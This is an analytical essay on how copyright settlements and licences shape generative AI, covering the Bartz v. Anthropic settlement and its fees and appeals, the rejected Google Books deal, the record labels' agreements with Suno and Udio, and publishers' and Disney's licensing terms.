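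In April, the new judge, Martínez-Olguín (2026), made objections easier to see by ordering the plaintiffs' lawyers to put further objections on the public docket and answer them in a revised draft order. But at the May 14 hearing, each objector had only a couple of minutes to speak, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). On July 20, Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement and overruled all 54 objections and comments.

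Many objectors thought the payment too low because statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work. Martínez-Olguín answered that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing. Even a win could have led to years of appeals, and other courts have warned that enormous statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's due process rights. One objector wanted her to order a trial. She replied that some members' willingness to risk a trial was no reason to refuse approval for the rest.

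The only amounts that changed were the payments to the lawyers and the named plaintiffs, which the judge controlled directly. The agreement capped the lawyers' request at 25% of the fund. They first asked for 20%, or $300 million, and later for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín instead based the fee on the value of their time, about $27.1 million at their usual rates, including work still to come. The reduced request was 6.92 times that sum, which she considered a windfall. She allowed 3.75 times, or $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund. The cut from $187.5 million is worth roughly $195 per claimed work. She also reduced the awards to the three named plaintiffs from $50,000 each to $15,000.

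Objectors also asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to name the sources behind its answers, and for an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the settlement. She struck objections from people outside the class, who have no standing to object, although Authors Alliance thought the most substantial objections came from them. The rules on class settlements protect class members from their own lawyers and from the defendant. Under those rules, neither judge had a reason to ask how the deal would affect rival developers, readers or the price of training data.

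### The appeals and the first payments

The settlement drew several late appeals. Writer Beware and Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that in August 2026 law firms that had worked with the class's lawyers, some for publishers and one for authors, challenged their exclusion from the fees. These appeals could not delay payments to authors, because under the agreement an appeal solely about fees or service awards does not postpone the settlement's effective date.

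A class member filed a more serious appeal on August 31, challenging the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments as well as the fees. This appeal could have delayed the payments. The court told the class member to refile it in the proper form. By October 23, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), the parties had told the court they expected to make the first payments in the week of November 23, so the appeal was apparently no longer an obstacle. The late November status notice on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website mentioned no appeal.

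The first instalment is about 70% of each award, or roughly $2,203 a book, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing in November made its final $450 million due within 30 days instead of by September 2027. The full award should come to a little over $3,100 a work, slightly more than the estimate, because owners of some listed works never claimed.

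Authors and publishers often share that sum. For most books, the claim form offered an equal split as a default, which either side could contest. Textbooks had no default because their contracts vary more. If the owners cannot agree, a special master appointed by the court decides, and the decision cannot be appealed. The settlement's main terms are public, but the publishing contracts that owners submit stay under seal, and the rulings on who owns what share of a book may never be made public. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) reports a complaint from textbook authors that this process is confusing, buggy and favours publishers.

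### Why the Google Books settlement failed

An earlier proposed class settlement over books would have done much more. Google had scanned millions of library books and shown short extracts in its search results, and authors and publishers sued in 2005. The settlement would have let Google continue scanning and sell access to complete books, sharing the revenue with the copyright owners. Google could have included out-of-print books unless the copyright owner told it not to.

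Judge Denny Chin rejected the proposed Google settlement in 2011, partly because it released future claims, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). A class action is meant to resolve a dispute over what the defendant has already done. The plaintiffs had sued over scanning and extracts, and Google had never sold whole books from its scans. Giving up the right to sue over a future use in effect licenses that use. Owners who had never heard of the settlement would have granted such a licence by doing nothing, whereas copyright law normally requires the user to ask first.

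The effect would have been greatest for "orphan works", books whose copyright owners nobody can find. Google would have gained the right to sell them, and a competitor could have obtained the same right only by copying the books, being sued in a class action and settling on similar terms. Chin thought Congress, rather than private parties with a commercial interest, should decide who may use orphan works and under what safeguards.

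| | Google Books proposal | Anthropic settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct at issue in the suit | Scanning library books and showing extracts | Downloading, keeping and using pirated books |
| Future use of the books | Google could sell access to whole books | No permission for any use |
| Effect on owners who did nothing | They lost past claims and, for out-of-print books, gave Google future rights | They lost past claims only |

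The Anthropic settlement avoided these problems by releasing only past claims. By mid-April nobody had claimed or opted out for about 40,000 of the listed works, and the owners of works that stayed unclaimed gave up their past claims without payment. But Anthropic cannot treat their silence as consent to train its next model. One objector complained that the release was too narrow, and Martínez-Olguín answered that a narrow release benefits the class. Alsup pointed out that the payment per work was about ten times the most that the Google proposal had offered for a book.

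This caution limits what a class settlement can do as governance. A system that licensed every book for AI training, with a fixed fee and a right to refuse, might suit many authors and small developers. After the Google decision, a class action is a poor way to create such a system, because most class members would never have agreed to it. A developer that wants to use books for future training has to get their owners' consent or persuade Congress to create a compulsory licence.

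### A price for piracy, but no rule on training

The settlement put a public price on downloading registered books from pirate sites, and Bloomberg Government called the deal a potential benchmark for similar claims. The settlement also released claims over past training, but Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, and the authors could have revived that claim only on appeal. Most of the payment was therefore probably for the piracy.

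Other courts do not have to apply the settlement's price. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that Anthropic denied wrongdoing and that no court gave a final judgment that it had infringed. The price also reflects the unusual pressure on Anthropic to settle. A developer facing a single author, or a group of authors with unregistered books, has much less reason to pay it. The sum may not deter a large company much, since $1.5 billion is less than 2% of the size of Anthropic's stock market listing.

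The settlement decided nothing about training. Aparna Sridhar, a lawyer for Anthropic, said after the final approval that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Her statement overstates the authority of a trial judge's ruling, which the settlement left in place but did not strengthen.

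Owners who opted out may still get a decision on both questions. About 100 authors and publishers, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, have brought a group of suits against Anthropic. Esquivel first heard of the settlement the day after the opt-out deadline, and a stroke delayed her request until March 30. She also said she had received no Spanish translation of the notice. Martínez-Olguín accepted her late request and one from her nephew and co-author, but refused the other late requests. If these plaintiffs win far more than $3,000 a work, the settlement will look cheap, and if they lose, later defendants will have a reason to offer less.

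## How record labels' settlements shaped AI music services

Record labels' settlements with Suno and Udio, two services that generate finished songs from short written requests, changed the services' products, whereas Anthropic's settlement with authors did not change its Claude models. The labels' settlements determined which models Suno and Udio may run and whether subscribers can keep a copy of what they make.

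The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio on June 24, 2024, as Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* recounts. The companies alleged infringement on an "almost unimaginable scale" and asked for an injunction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025). They later added a claim that the services had ripped audio from YouTube. Both services have admitted using a downloading tool to take training audio from YouTube, but they defend the training as fair use.

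### Three settlements in four weeks

Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025. Warner settled with Udio on November 19 and with Suno on November 25. Each agreement ended a lawsuit and included a licence for a new service.

Sony has not settled with Udio or Suno. In New York, it tried to add about 30,000 recordings to its case against Udio, which covered 333. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused in June 2026, so Sony filed a second suit over 30,117 recordings (Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’*). Universal and Sony are still suing Suno together in Boston, where they filed a second suit in September 2026 over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026)). Suno has asked the judge to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first, which covers 560 recordings.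 The main motions in the first case are due on June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. In Germany, a Munich court already ruled against Suno in July 2026, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The case involved six well-known works, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

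One of the two licensed services promised for 2026 in the settlements has launched. Suno released its v6 models on September 9, with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe as partners, and retired its earlier models (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026)). In the summer, Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* reported that Udio's licensed service, an app called Starstruck, was still due in 2026. The app seems not to have launched by early December.

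Universal has meanwhile licensed other companies to build remixing tools. It signed with Spotify in May 2026 and with the audio company ElevenLabs in September (Universal Music Group, 2026). Spotify plans to launch its tool in early 2027, at perhaps $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

### What Universal and Udio agreed

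The contract is confidential, but Udio and Universal announced its main terms in a joint press release. Udio paid Universal for its past conduct in what Universal Music Group (2025) called a "compensatory legal settlement". The payment term binds only Udio and changed nothing for users. The companies did not disclose the amount, which is hard to estimate from the law alone because the range of possible damages is so wide. In Sony's second suit, the maximum statutory damages would exceed $4.5 billion, while the $200 per recording that Udio proposes as a fallback would total about $6 million.

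Udio also took licences for both recordings and compositions, which have separate copyrights. A label usually owns the recording, and a songwriter or publisher owns the composition. An AI-generated cover uses the composition even if every sound in it is new. Universal has a publishing arm and could license both, but many of the compositions on its recordings belong to other publishers. That helps explain why Udio later signed with the publisher Kobalt and the National Music Publishers' Association.

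The licences also affect who owns the generated recordings. Hu's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* describes a private webinar in April 2026 at which Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, demonstrated the app to Kobalt's members. Sanchez said that a generated recording would belong to whoever holds the participating artist's rights, so the fans who pay to make and hear it will not own it.

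Universal's artists can choose whether to take part. Those who do will be paid both for training and for the songs that users generate, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*. This is a concession, because a label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the performer. Starstruck users will have to pick a participating artist and a song, which lets the app credit the right people for those choices but not for everything else in the training data. Sanchez told the webinar that tracing how other songs had influenced an output was very difficult and perhaps impossible. Payment for training must therefore follow some other formula, which the companies have not published.

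Udio promised to train the new service's models on authorised and licensed music. The promise covers more than Universal's catalogue, so it should also protect musicians who have no deal with Udio. Engineers can't simply delete a song from a trained model, so the dependable way to keep such a promise is to train a new one. Users then lose the old model and whatever they liked about its sound. Outsiders have no way to check the training data. Some of the labels suing Udio have been able to inspect it since March 2025, in secured rooms at its lawyers' office, but they got that access through the lawsuit. The press release mentions no right to audit.

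Udio had to add fingerprinting and filtering to its existing service while the new one was in development. Fingerprinting software computes a compact signature from audio and compares it with a database of known recordings, and a filter can then block a match. The settlement was only partly responsible for these controls, because Udio had already announced in April 2025 that Audible Magic, a content identification company, would watermark its songs and help stop users from uploading music they did not own.

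The terms that affected users most ended downloads and confined songs to Udio's own platform, which the press release called a "walled garden". Subscribers could still play and share songs there, but they could no longer save a file and release it on a streaming service. In July 2026 Udio added digital rights management, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Such software encrypts a stream and gives the key only to approved players. It can't stop someone from recording the sound as it plays, so Starstruck will also put an inaudible watermark in every song and give distributors and streaming services fingerprints for blocking uploads. Those companies did not sign the settlement, and Hu points out that the restrictions will be only as effective as the companies are willing to make them by checking uploads.

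### Warner's different bargain with Suno

Warner settled similar claims against Udio and Suno within a week, yet subscribers to the two services now face very different rules.

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads for paying users | None | 20 or 60 a month, with more for sale |
| Downloads for free users | None | Seven in total, for personal use |
| Release or sale elsewhere | Not allowed | Allowed for most songs downloaded on a paid plan |
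| Older models | Stay in use until the new service launches | Retired in September 2026 |
| Licensed service | Apparently not yet launched | Launched in September 2026 |

When the deal was announced, Suno's chief executive assured users in *A new chapter in music creation* (Shulman, 2025) that downloads were not going away. Limits on downloads took effect on September 3, 2026. Until then, subscribers to the Pro plan, at $8 to $10 a month, and the Premier plan, at $24 to $30, could download without limit. Premier subscribers still can if they work in Suno Studio, its professional editing tool. The limits also apply to songs made before they took effect, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). A Pro subscriber with 200 old songs would need ten months to export them all without paying extra.

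Suno's new terms of service forbid users to get around the download limits by recording or ripping a stream. They also let the company mark each file with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. The final rules are looser than the ones Warner announced in 2025, under which free users would have had no downloads. People outside the contract can't tell whether Warner agreed to the change or let it pass.

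Bargaining power probably explains more of the difference between Udio and Suno than the law does. Suno could afford to keep fighting. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* notes that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion days before its settlement. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, later argued publicly for "open studios, not walled gardens". Universal wants walled gardens, and Hu reports that its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, singled out Suno's lack of interest in building them when discussing the litigation.

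Under Warner's deal with Suno, artists and songwriters can decide whether new AI songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions, but the announced terms do not mention a right to keep recordings out of the training data.

It is also unclear what Suno trained v6 on. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said the company built the models from scratch without data from Universal or Sony, using licensed data and information about which songs users preferred. Constantin (2026) objects in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much of them. Universal and Sony allege in their second suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. If they are right, the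 settlement has led to another disputed model, although it was meant to replace one.

### What remains secret

The companies have not disclosed what Suno and Udio paid, whether the labels received shares in them, or how long the licences last. Even a published price for the Warner settlement would be hard to interpret, because Suno bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner as part of the same deal.

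Later deals show that Universal and Udio are each free to work with other companies. Udio signed with Warner and several independent music groups, and Universal signed with ElevenLabs and Spotify. The Universal-Udio agreement could still include a narrower promise, such as a head start on a particular feature.

The labels also have not disclosed how they divide the money with artists. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over the division in June 2026 (Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026)). When v6 launched, Constantin wrote that the labels were being paid immediately, while artists would have to wait for a product that did not yet exist.

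### Gains for musicians and losses for subscribers

The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, welcomed Universal's deal on the day it was announced. In *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, he argued that it disproved the claim that paying for training was unrealistic. Artists would be asked first, and would earn money both from training and from songs obviously based on theirs. Newton-Rex also valued the walled garden, because songs confined to Udio could not add to the AI-generated music on streaming services. Deezer had recently reported that such music made up 28% of its daily uploads.

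The case for consent and pay is strong, provided the money reaches the artists. The effect on streaming services is more doubtful, because anyone who wants files can use Suno instead. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers (Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026)). Even if all of them were on the cheaper plan, their allowances would total 40 million songs a month. The caps should hinder a fraudster who exports thousands of tracks from one account, which is Suno's stated reason for them, but they still allow everyone else plenty of exports.

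Udio's subscribers reacted badly to losing downloads, and some cancelled, according to Particle.news' *UMG Settles With Udio, Paves Way for Licensed AI Music Platform*, though it gives no numbers. Hu found that by spring 2026, Udio's most popular tracks were getting about 100 plays a month, while Suno's were getting more than 200,000. Hu blames the walled garden, since much of the appeal of making a song is sharing it. The comparison can't prove this, because it includes no figures from before the settlement and Udio was by then neglecting its website in favour of the new app. But it suggests that artists may earn little from a well-protected service if few people use it.

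Sanchez defends the restrictions as a condition of the artists' participation. At an event reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*, he said that most rights holders need "a highly controlled ecosystem" to be comfortable with the technology. That is a good reason to confine songs based on a participating artist's voice or recordings to the service, but a weaker reason to stop subscribers from downloading songs they made earlier from their own lyrics, on the understanding that they could download them.

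Suno's customers kept more, but they also had no say in the changes. The only remedy that Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* offered people who had bought a year's subscription with unlimited downloads was to cancel. In the same update, Suno revised its arbitration agreement, which governs how users can bring complaints against the company. Restrictions like these count as governance by the test set out earlier.

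### Could a court have ordered the same terms?

A court could have imposed some of these terms after a verdict, but probably not the ones users noticed most. US copyright law lets a judge order reasonable measures to prevent infringement, usually after the plaintiff shows that money alone would not be enough.

A court could have awarded damages for past copying, which would have been routine. It could also have forbidden further copying of the labels' recordings, as Sony is now asking the court in New York to do. Such an order would normally protect only the plaintiffs' works, whereas Udio's promise covers all the music in its new models. It is less clear that a court could have ordered the old models retired. Judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, but it is disputed whether a trained model counts as one.

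In 2001 a US court set a precedent for filtering when it ordered Napster, a file-sharing service, to block recordings that the labels had identified. But Napster's users were exchanging exact copies, whereas a song made with Suno may contain no copied sound. US law lets anyone imitate a recording's sound as long as they do not duplicate the recording itself. A judge would therefore struggle to justify banning downloads of songs that do not infringe copyright.

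The labels argue that large amounts of machine-made music dilute the market for the recordings used in training, even when no output copies any of them. If the Boston court accepts this argument, it will help the labels defeat the fair use defence. But the infringement would still be the copying for training, and a court order would have to address that copying. The walled garden gave Universal protection against dilution without requiring it to win the argument.

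A judge who found that a whole service depended on infringement might shut it down. A company facing that risk has good reason to accept a walled garden instead, and this may well be why Udio agreed to one. The threat of an injunction can therefore lead companies to accept terms that the injunction would not contain.

Other settlement terms are further from what a court would order. Judges occasionally let a losing defendant continue in return for a royalty, but they would not order Universal to build a new product with Udio. Artists' control over their names and voices rests mostly on state laws that the labels did not sue under. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists are making those claims against Suno in a separate suit. Suno lets free users download seven songs and lets Premier subscribers export three times as many as Pro subscribers. These limits are commercial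 terms that copyright law does not dictate, and Suno can revise them without asking a judge.

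## What AI licences with publishers and studios require

The record labels got their licences by suing, but most news and book publishers that have signed with AI developers did so without a lawsuit. The publishers' contracts mainly settle what text the developer gets, how it may use the text and what it pays. Almost all of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders know them from press releases, stock market announcements and leaks. These sources give much more detail about products than about what happens when a party breaches the contract.

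### What a developer receives and may do with it

Smith (2025) explains in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* that the two sides have to agree on which content the developer wants and how it will be used before they can set a price. Smith is general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of US publishers. The developer may want an archive, a live feed, or access through an API, which lets its software request articles as it needs them. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP) licensed OpenAI to train on stories going back to 1985, according to Press Gazette, a British trade paper that tracks news publishers' AI deals and lawsuits. AP also supplies a live feed for Google's Gemini chatbot.

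A licence can allow training, retrieval, display or any combination of these. In retrieval, the system looks up articles when a user asks a question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Display means showing the user summaries or extracts. Le Monde allowed OpenAI both to train on its journalism and to summarise it, but its later licence to Perplexity, an AI search company, excludes training. The New York Times lets Amazon train its own models and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant.

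A publisher has more leverage under a retrieval licence than under a training licence. A developer that answers questions about the news needs fresh articles every day, so the publisher can enforce a retrieval licence by cutting off the supply. Once a model has been trained on its articles, the publisher has little left to withhold. In at least one case, access also mattered more to a developer than permission. Mumsnet's founder said that when the parenting forum offered OpenAI a licence, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that were hard to get online.

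Announcements often blur these distinctions. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group that defends fair use, notes in its survey *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* that it is not always clear whether a publisher has sold access, permission to train or permission to use its work in answers. Smith writes that some developers claim to license only "access to" works, and Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, suspects that they do so to protect their fair use defence. Google's December 2025 agreements with The Guardian, The Washington Post and others reportedly involve payment, but Google calls them a pilot programme and Press Gazette says they are not licences.

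In these licences, developers most often promise attribution and links. Perplexity agreed to include a link each time it uses a Le Monde article to write an answer. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, also got limits on how much text Microsoft's products may reproduce word for word.

Press Gazette's summaries mention no duty to delete a publisher's text when a licence ends and no right to audit the developer, though the confidential parts of the deals may include such terms. The closest public equivalent to an audit right is access to usage data. Perplexity's partners can see which of their articles appear often in answers that earn money, and the British newspaper group Reach expects its contract with Amazon to give it more visibility of how Amazon uses its work. A publisher that is paid by usage but has no audit right still has to rely on the developer's count.

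### Who has signed and who is suing

At the end of May 2026, Press Gazette listed 41 deals and 23 legal disputes. OpenAI was the buyer in 17 of the deals and a defendant in 13 of the disputes, while Perplexity had five deals and six disputes. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker from the public relations site Everything-PR, still put the number of deals at just over 40 on November 26. It warns that most of them have not been confirmed by both parties.

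The totals are rough because one of the 41 entries covers more than 500 publications that signed with ProRata, an AI search start-up, and one of the 23 disputes, Mumsnet's, began with a lawyer's letter. Public Knowledge counted more than 100 deals and 700 news brands in 2025. Stratton adds nearly 4,000 agreements that Dow Jones, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, made with other news publishers about AI use of their work.

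Many publishers license their content to some AI developers while suing others. The New York Times licenses content to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. News Corp, the parent of Dow Jones, licenses content to OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity. CNN signed a deal with Meta in December 2025 and sued Perplexity in May 2026, after the two had failed to agree on a licence. CNN now cites those talks as evidence that Perplexity knew it had no permission. A developer therefore takes a legal risk by opening negotiations that may end without a licence.

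OpenAI seems to have lost interest in new deals with news publishers. Its latest on Press Gazette's list is with The Washington Post, from April 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google account for seven of the 12 newer entries. According to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more, and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. Anthropic is not a buyer in any of Press Gazette's 41 entries, though Everything-PR lists a reported deal with AP.

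Book publishers have also signed licences. Stratton names HarperCollins, Wiley, Oxford University Press, De Gruyter Brill and Informa, and notes that a licence with a single publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, the Anthropic settlement covered fewer than 500,000 and required a class action.

Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, uses such figures to argue that licensing professional work is feasible. Contracts with 15 large news groups would cover 10% to 13% of the web addresses in three datasets of the kind used to train language models. So few contracts could cover most professional journalism, which supports Stratton's point. But more than 85% of the addresses would remain unlicensed, and much of that material is forum posts, reviews and personal sites whose owners have no licensing department.

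### What developers pay

Most of the 44 deals tracked in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* combine a fixed payment with one based on usage. The fixed payment gives the publisher income even if nobody uses the product. Some newer deals rely on usage or shared revenue instead. Amazon pays Reach according to use, ProRata promises publishers half of the revenue from answers that draw on their work, and Perplexity shares 80% of a pool of subscription revenue from its Comet browser. If a product earns little, even a large share of its revenue may be worth less than a modest flat fee.

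The companies seldom publish prices, so the best-known figures come from newspapers. The table separates what at least one party disclosed from what the press reported.

| Agreement | Disclosed terms | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, 2023 | Archive from 1985 onwards, for training | A safeguard for AP as an early signer |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Content from major US, UK and Australian titles | About $250 million over five years |
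| Informa and Microsoft, 2024 | Non-exclusive access; more than $10 million at first, then three annual payments | None |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Training, summaries and short excerpts | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reach and Amazon, 2026 | Payment based on usage | None |

Even the figure for News Corp's deal with OpenAI is uncertain. Press Gazette reports more than $250 million, while Media Operator's *Key questions around OpenAI’s licensing deals with publishers* puts it at up to $250 million in cash and credits for OpenAI's services. Both rely on The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they are worth less than cash to a publisher that would not have bought the services anyway.

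Some evidence suggests that one deal's price influences the next. If News Corp's OpenAI contract is worth $250 million over five years, it averages $50 million a year. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. The match may be a coincidence, since the Meta deal covers only US and UK titles and may involve no credits. But a seller with one contract at $50 million a year has an obvious opening figure for the next. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, thought in 2024 that a market price was emerging.

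Large licensing payments may go only to the biggest publishers. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Future, a British magazine publisher, told investors that its payment from OpenAI was "not financially material".

In 2025, before News Corp's deal with Meta, Public Knowledge estimated that AI companies had committed $3 billion to news publishers, but it gave no breakdown. News Corp's contract with OpenAI, the largest on record, would be about a twelfth of that total, and the other reported prices are much smaller. If the estimate is right, most of the money is in contracts whose prices nobody has published. The companies also may not pay everything they have committed, especially when part of it depends on usage.

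### Disney's characters in Sora

A film studio can license a character as well as a film. Copyright protects a character such as Darth Vader apart from any particular image, so a newly generated picture of him may infringe even if it matches no frame of *Star Wars*. In *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, says that developers must either filter out such characters or get permission to generate them. In Sag's view, developers have a strong case that training is fair use, so studios are selling permission for outputs that would otherwise infringe.

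Disney and OpenAI announced an agreement of this type on December 11, 2025. For three years, it would have let users make short videos with OpenAI's Sora and images with ChatGPT using over 200 of Disney's characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. All were cartoons, creatures or masked characters, according to a press release quoted in Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026). Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and use its technology.

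Disney's licence to OpenAI excluded performers' likenesses and voices. A user could have asked for Iron Man in his armour, for example, but not for the face or voice of the actor who played him. Disney also attached a long "brand appendix" of uses it did not want, and the companies set up a joint committee to monitor what users made, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). The barred uses reportedly included sex, drugs, alcohol and appearances alongside other companies' characters (The New York Times, cited in *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*).

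A copyright owner that can refuse permission altogether can usually attach conditions to it, including ones that copyright law doesn't impose, such as a ban on showing a cartoon character drinking beer. These conditions would have bound every Sora user, although none of them had signed the contract or could read the appendix.

Accounts of other basic terms conflict. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* describes a licence to train Sora on the characters, while 92.9 The Wave, a local radio station's site, reports that the agreement prohibited training on Disney content. The first source also describes OpenAI paying Disney an undisclosed rate for each use, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licensing fee.

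On March 24, 2026, less than four months after the announcement, OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora and winding down the partnership. Most of the three-year term remained. The appendix and the monitoring committee no longer had a purpose, because there was no permission left for them to limit. Disney still owned its characters, so ordinary copyright law again applied to anyone generating them. The contract had never given performers any rights that they could now enforce.

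Sag had called the agreement "the template for the future", and Disney still favours licensing. In August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok users make short videos from its films and shows (CBS News, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*). In November it joined with Adobe to develop models tailored to its properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). But OpenAI's promises don't bind TikTok or Adobe, so Disney had to negotiate its limits again each time. A statute on performers' likenesses would have applied to all three developers and remained in force after Sora ended.

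### Clauses that reach beyond one deal

Some contract terms depend on other contracts. The clearest example is a most-favoured-nation clause, in which the developer promises to match any better terms it later gives someone else. The evidence for these clauses in AI licences comes largely from one report. PYMNTS's *AP’s Licensing Deal With OpenAI Includes First-Mover Safeguard* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that AP won such protection in 2023 because nobody yet knew what training data was worth.

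These clauses can hold prices down as well as push them up. Suppose that ten publishers each receive $5 million a year and have the clause, and an eleventh asks for $8 million. Agreeing would cost the developer an extra $38 million a year, made up of $8 million for the newcomer and $3 million more for each of the other ten. The developer therefore has a strong reason to refuse, even if the eleventh publisher's work is worth $8 million to it. If it does agree, one publisher's negotiation raises the price paid to the other ten. The clause is hard to enforce when contracts are secret, unless the developer has to report its other deals or let an auditor see them. The developer can also dispute whether two deals are comparable, for instance if it pays the newcomer partly in technology credits.

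Exclusivity instead denies competitors a licence. It is better documented, and seems to be rare in news. Informa's contract is non-exclusive, and the owner of the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith said the same of its OpenAI deal, according to Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals*. Dotdash Meredith, since renamed People Inc, later signed with Microsoft and Meta. Disney gave OpenAI exclusivity for one year of their three-year deal, its chief executive, Bob Iger, said in an interview reported in Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025). Exclusive news contracts remain possible. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta declined to prohibit agreements giving Google sole access to a publisher's content.

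A covenant not to sue is a promise to bring no claim over specified conduct. A licence permits future use, but a developer that has already trained on a publisher's archive will also want protection from claims over that training. The Verge wrote in May 2024 only that OpenAI's deals with The Atlantic and Vox Media "appear" to protect it from copyright suits. As of May 2026, no publisher on Press Gazette's lists was both licensing to a developer and suing it. This is indirect evidence that covenants are common, but publishers may simply avoid suing their customers.

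There is even less evidence of indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses if an outsider sues. A developer might want one in case a newspaper's archive contains photographs or freelance articles that the paper had no right to license, and a publisher might want one in case a chatbot attributes an invented, defamatory story to it. Lawyers on each side have presumably raised these risks, but none of the deal summaries on Press Gazette's tracker mentions an indemnity, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether a standard term has developed.

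### Collective licences and machine-readable terms

Publishers have also tried to write general terms that any developer could accept without a separate negotiation. In a collective licence, many owners authorise one organisation to grant permission, collect the money and divide it among them. Smith distinguishes between voluntary schemes, which owners choose to join, compulsory schemes, and extended collective licences, which include non-members unless they opt out. EU law allows member states to adopt extended licences under certain conditions. The United States has none, and the Copyright Office found little support when it considered a pilot for mass digitisation.

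Photocopying shows that a voluntary licensing scheme can become a norm. The Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit set up by publishers, began selling a blanket photocopying licence in 1978. Many companies bought it before any court had decided whether they needed one, according to Bill Rosenblatt's article for CEPA. One purchase covered a large catalogue, which was easier than asking each journal. In July 2024 the Center extended the licence to cover the use of works in companies' internal AI systems. According to Stratton, this was the first voluntary collective licence for that purpose. Its customers are businesses that use AI internally, so it does not settle what OpenAI or Google should pay to train a public chatbot.

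The News/Media Alliance has negotiated collective terms with two developers, ProRata in 2025 and the image-generation company Bria in March 2026. Its 2,200 members can each choose whether to join the Bria licence, and those that join will be paid according to how often Bria's product uses their content. Collective terms save publishers and developers the cost of negotiating separately, but neither ProRata nor Bria is among the largest developers.

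Owners of the most valuable work have less reason to join a collective licence. Stratton expects most book publishers to prefer direct deals in most circumstances, and Smith warns that an organisation representing many members has less room to experiment than a single publisher. A collective licence without the biggest publishers is less attractive to developers. The Columbia Journalism Review cites the journalist Kari McMahon's argument that publishers' hasty contracts with AI companies could also make common standards harder to agree on.

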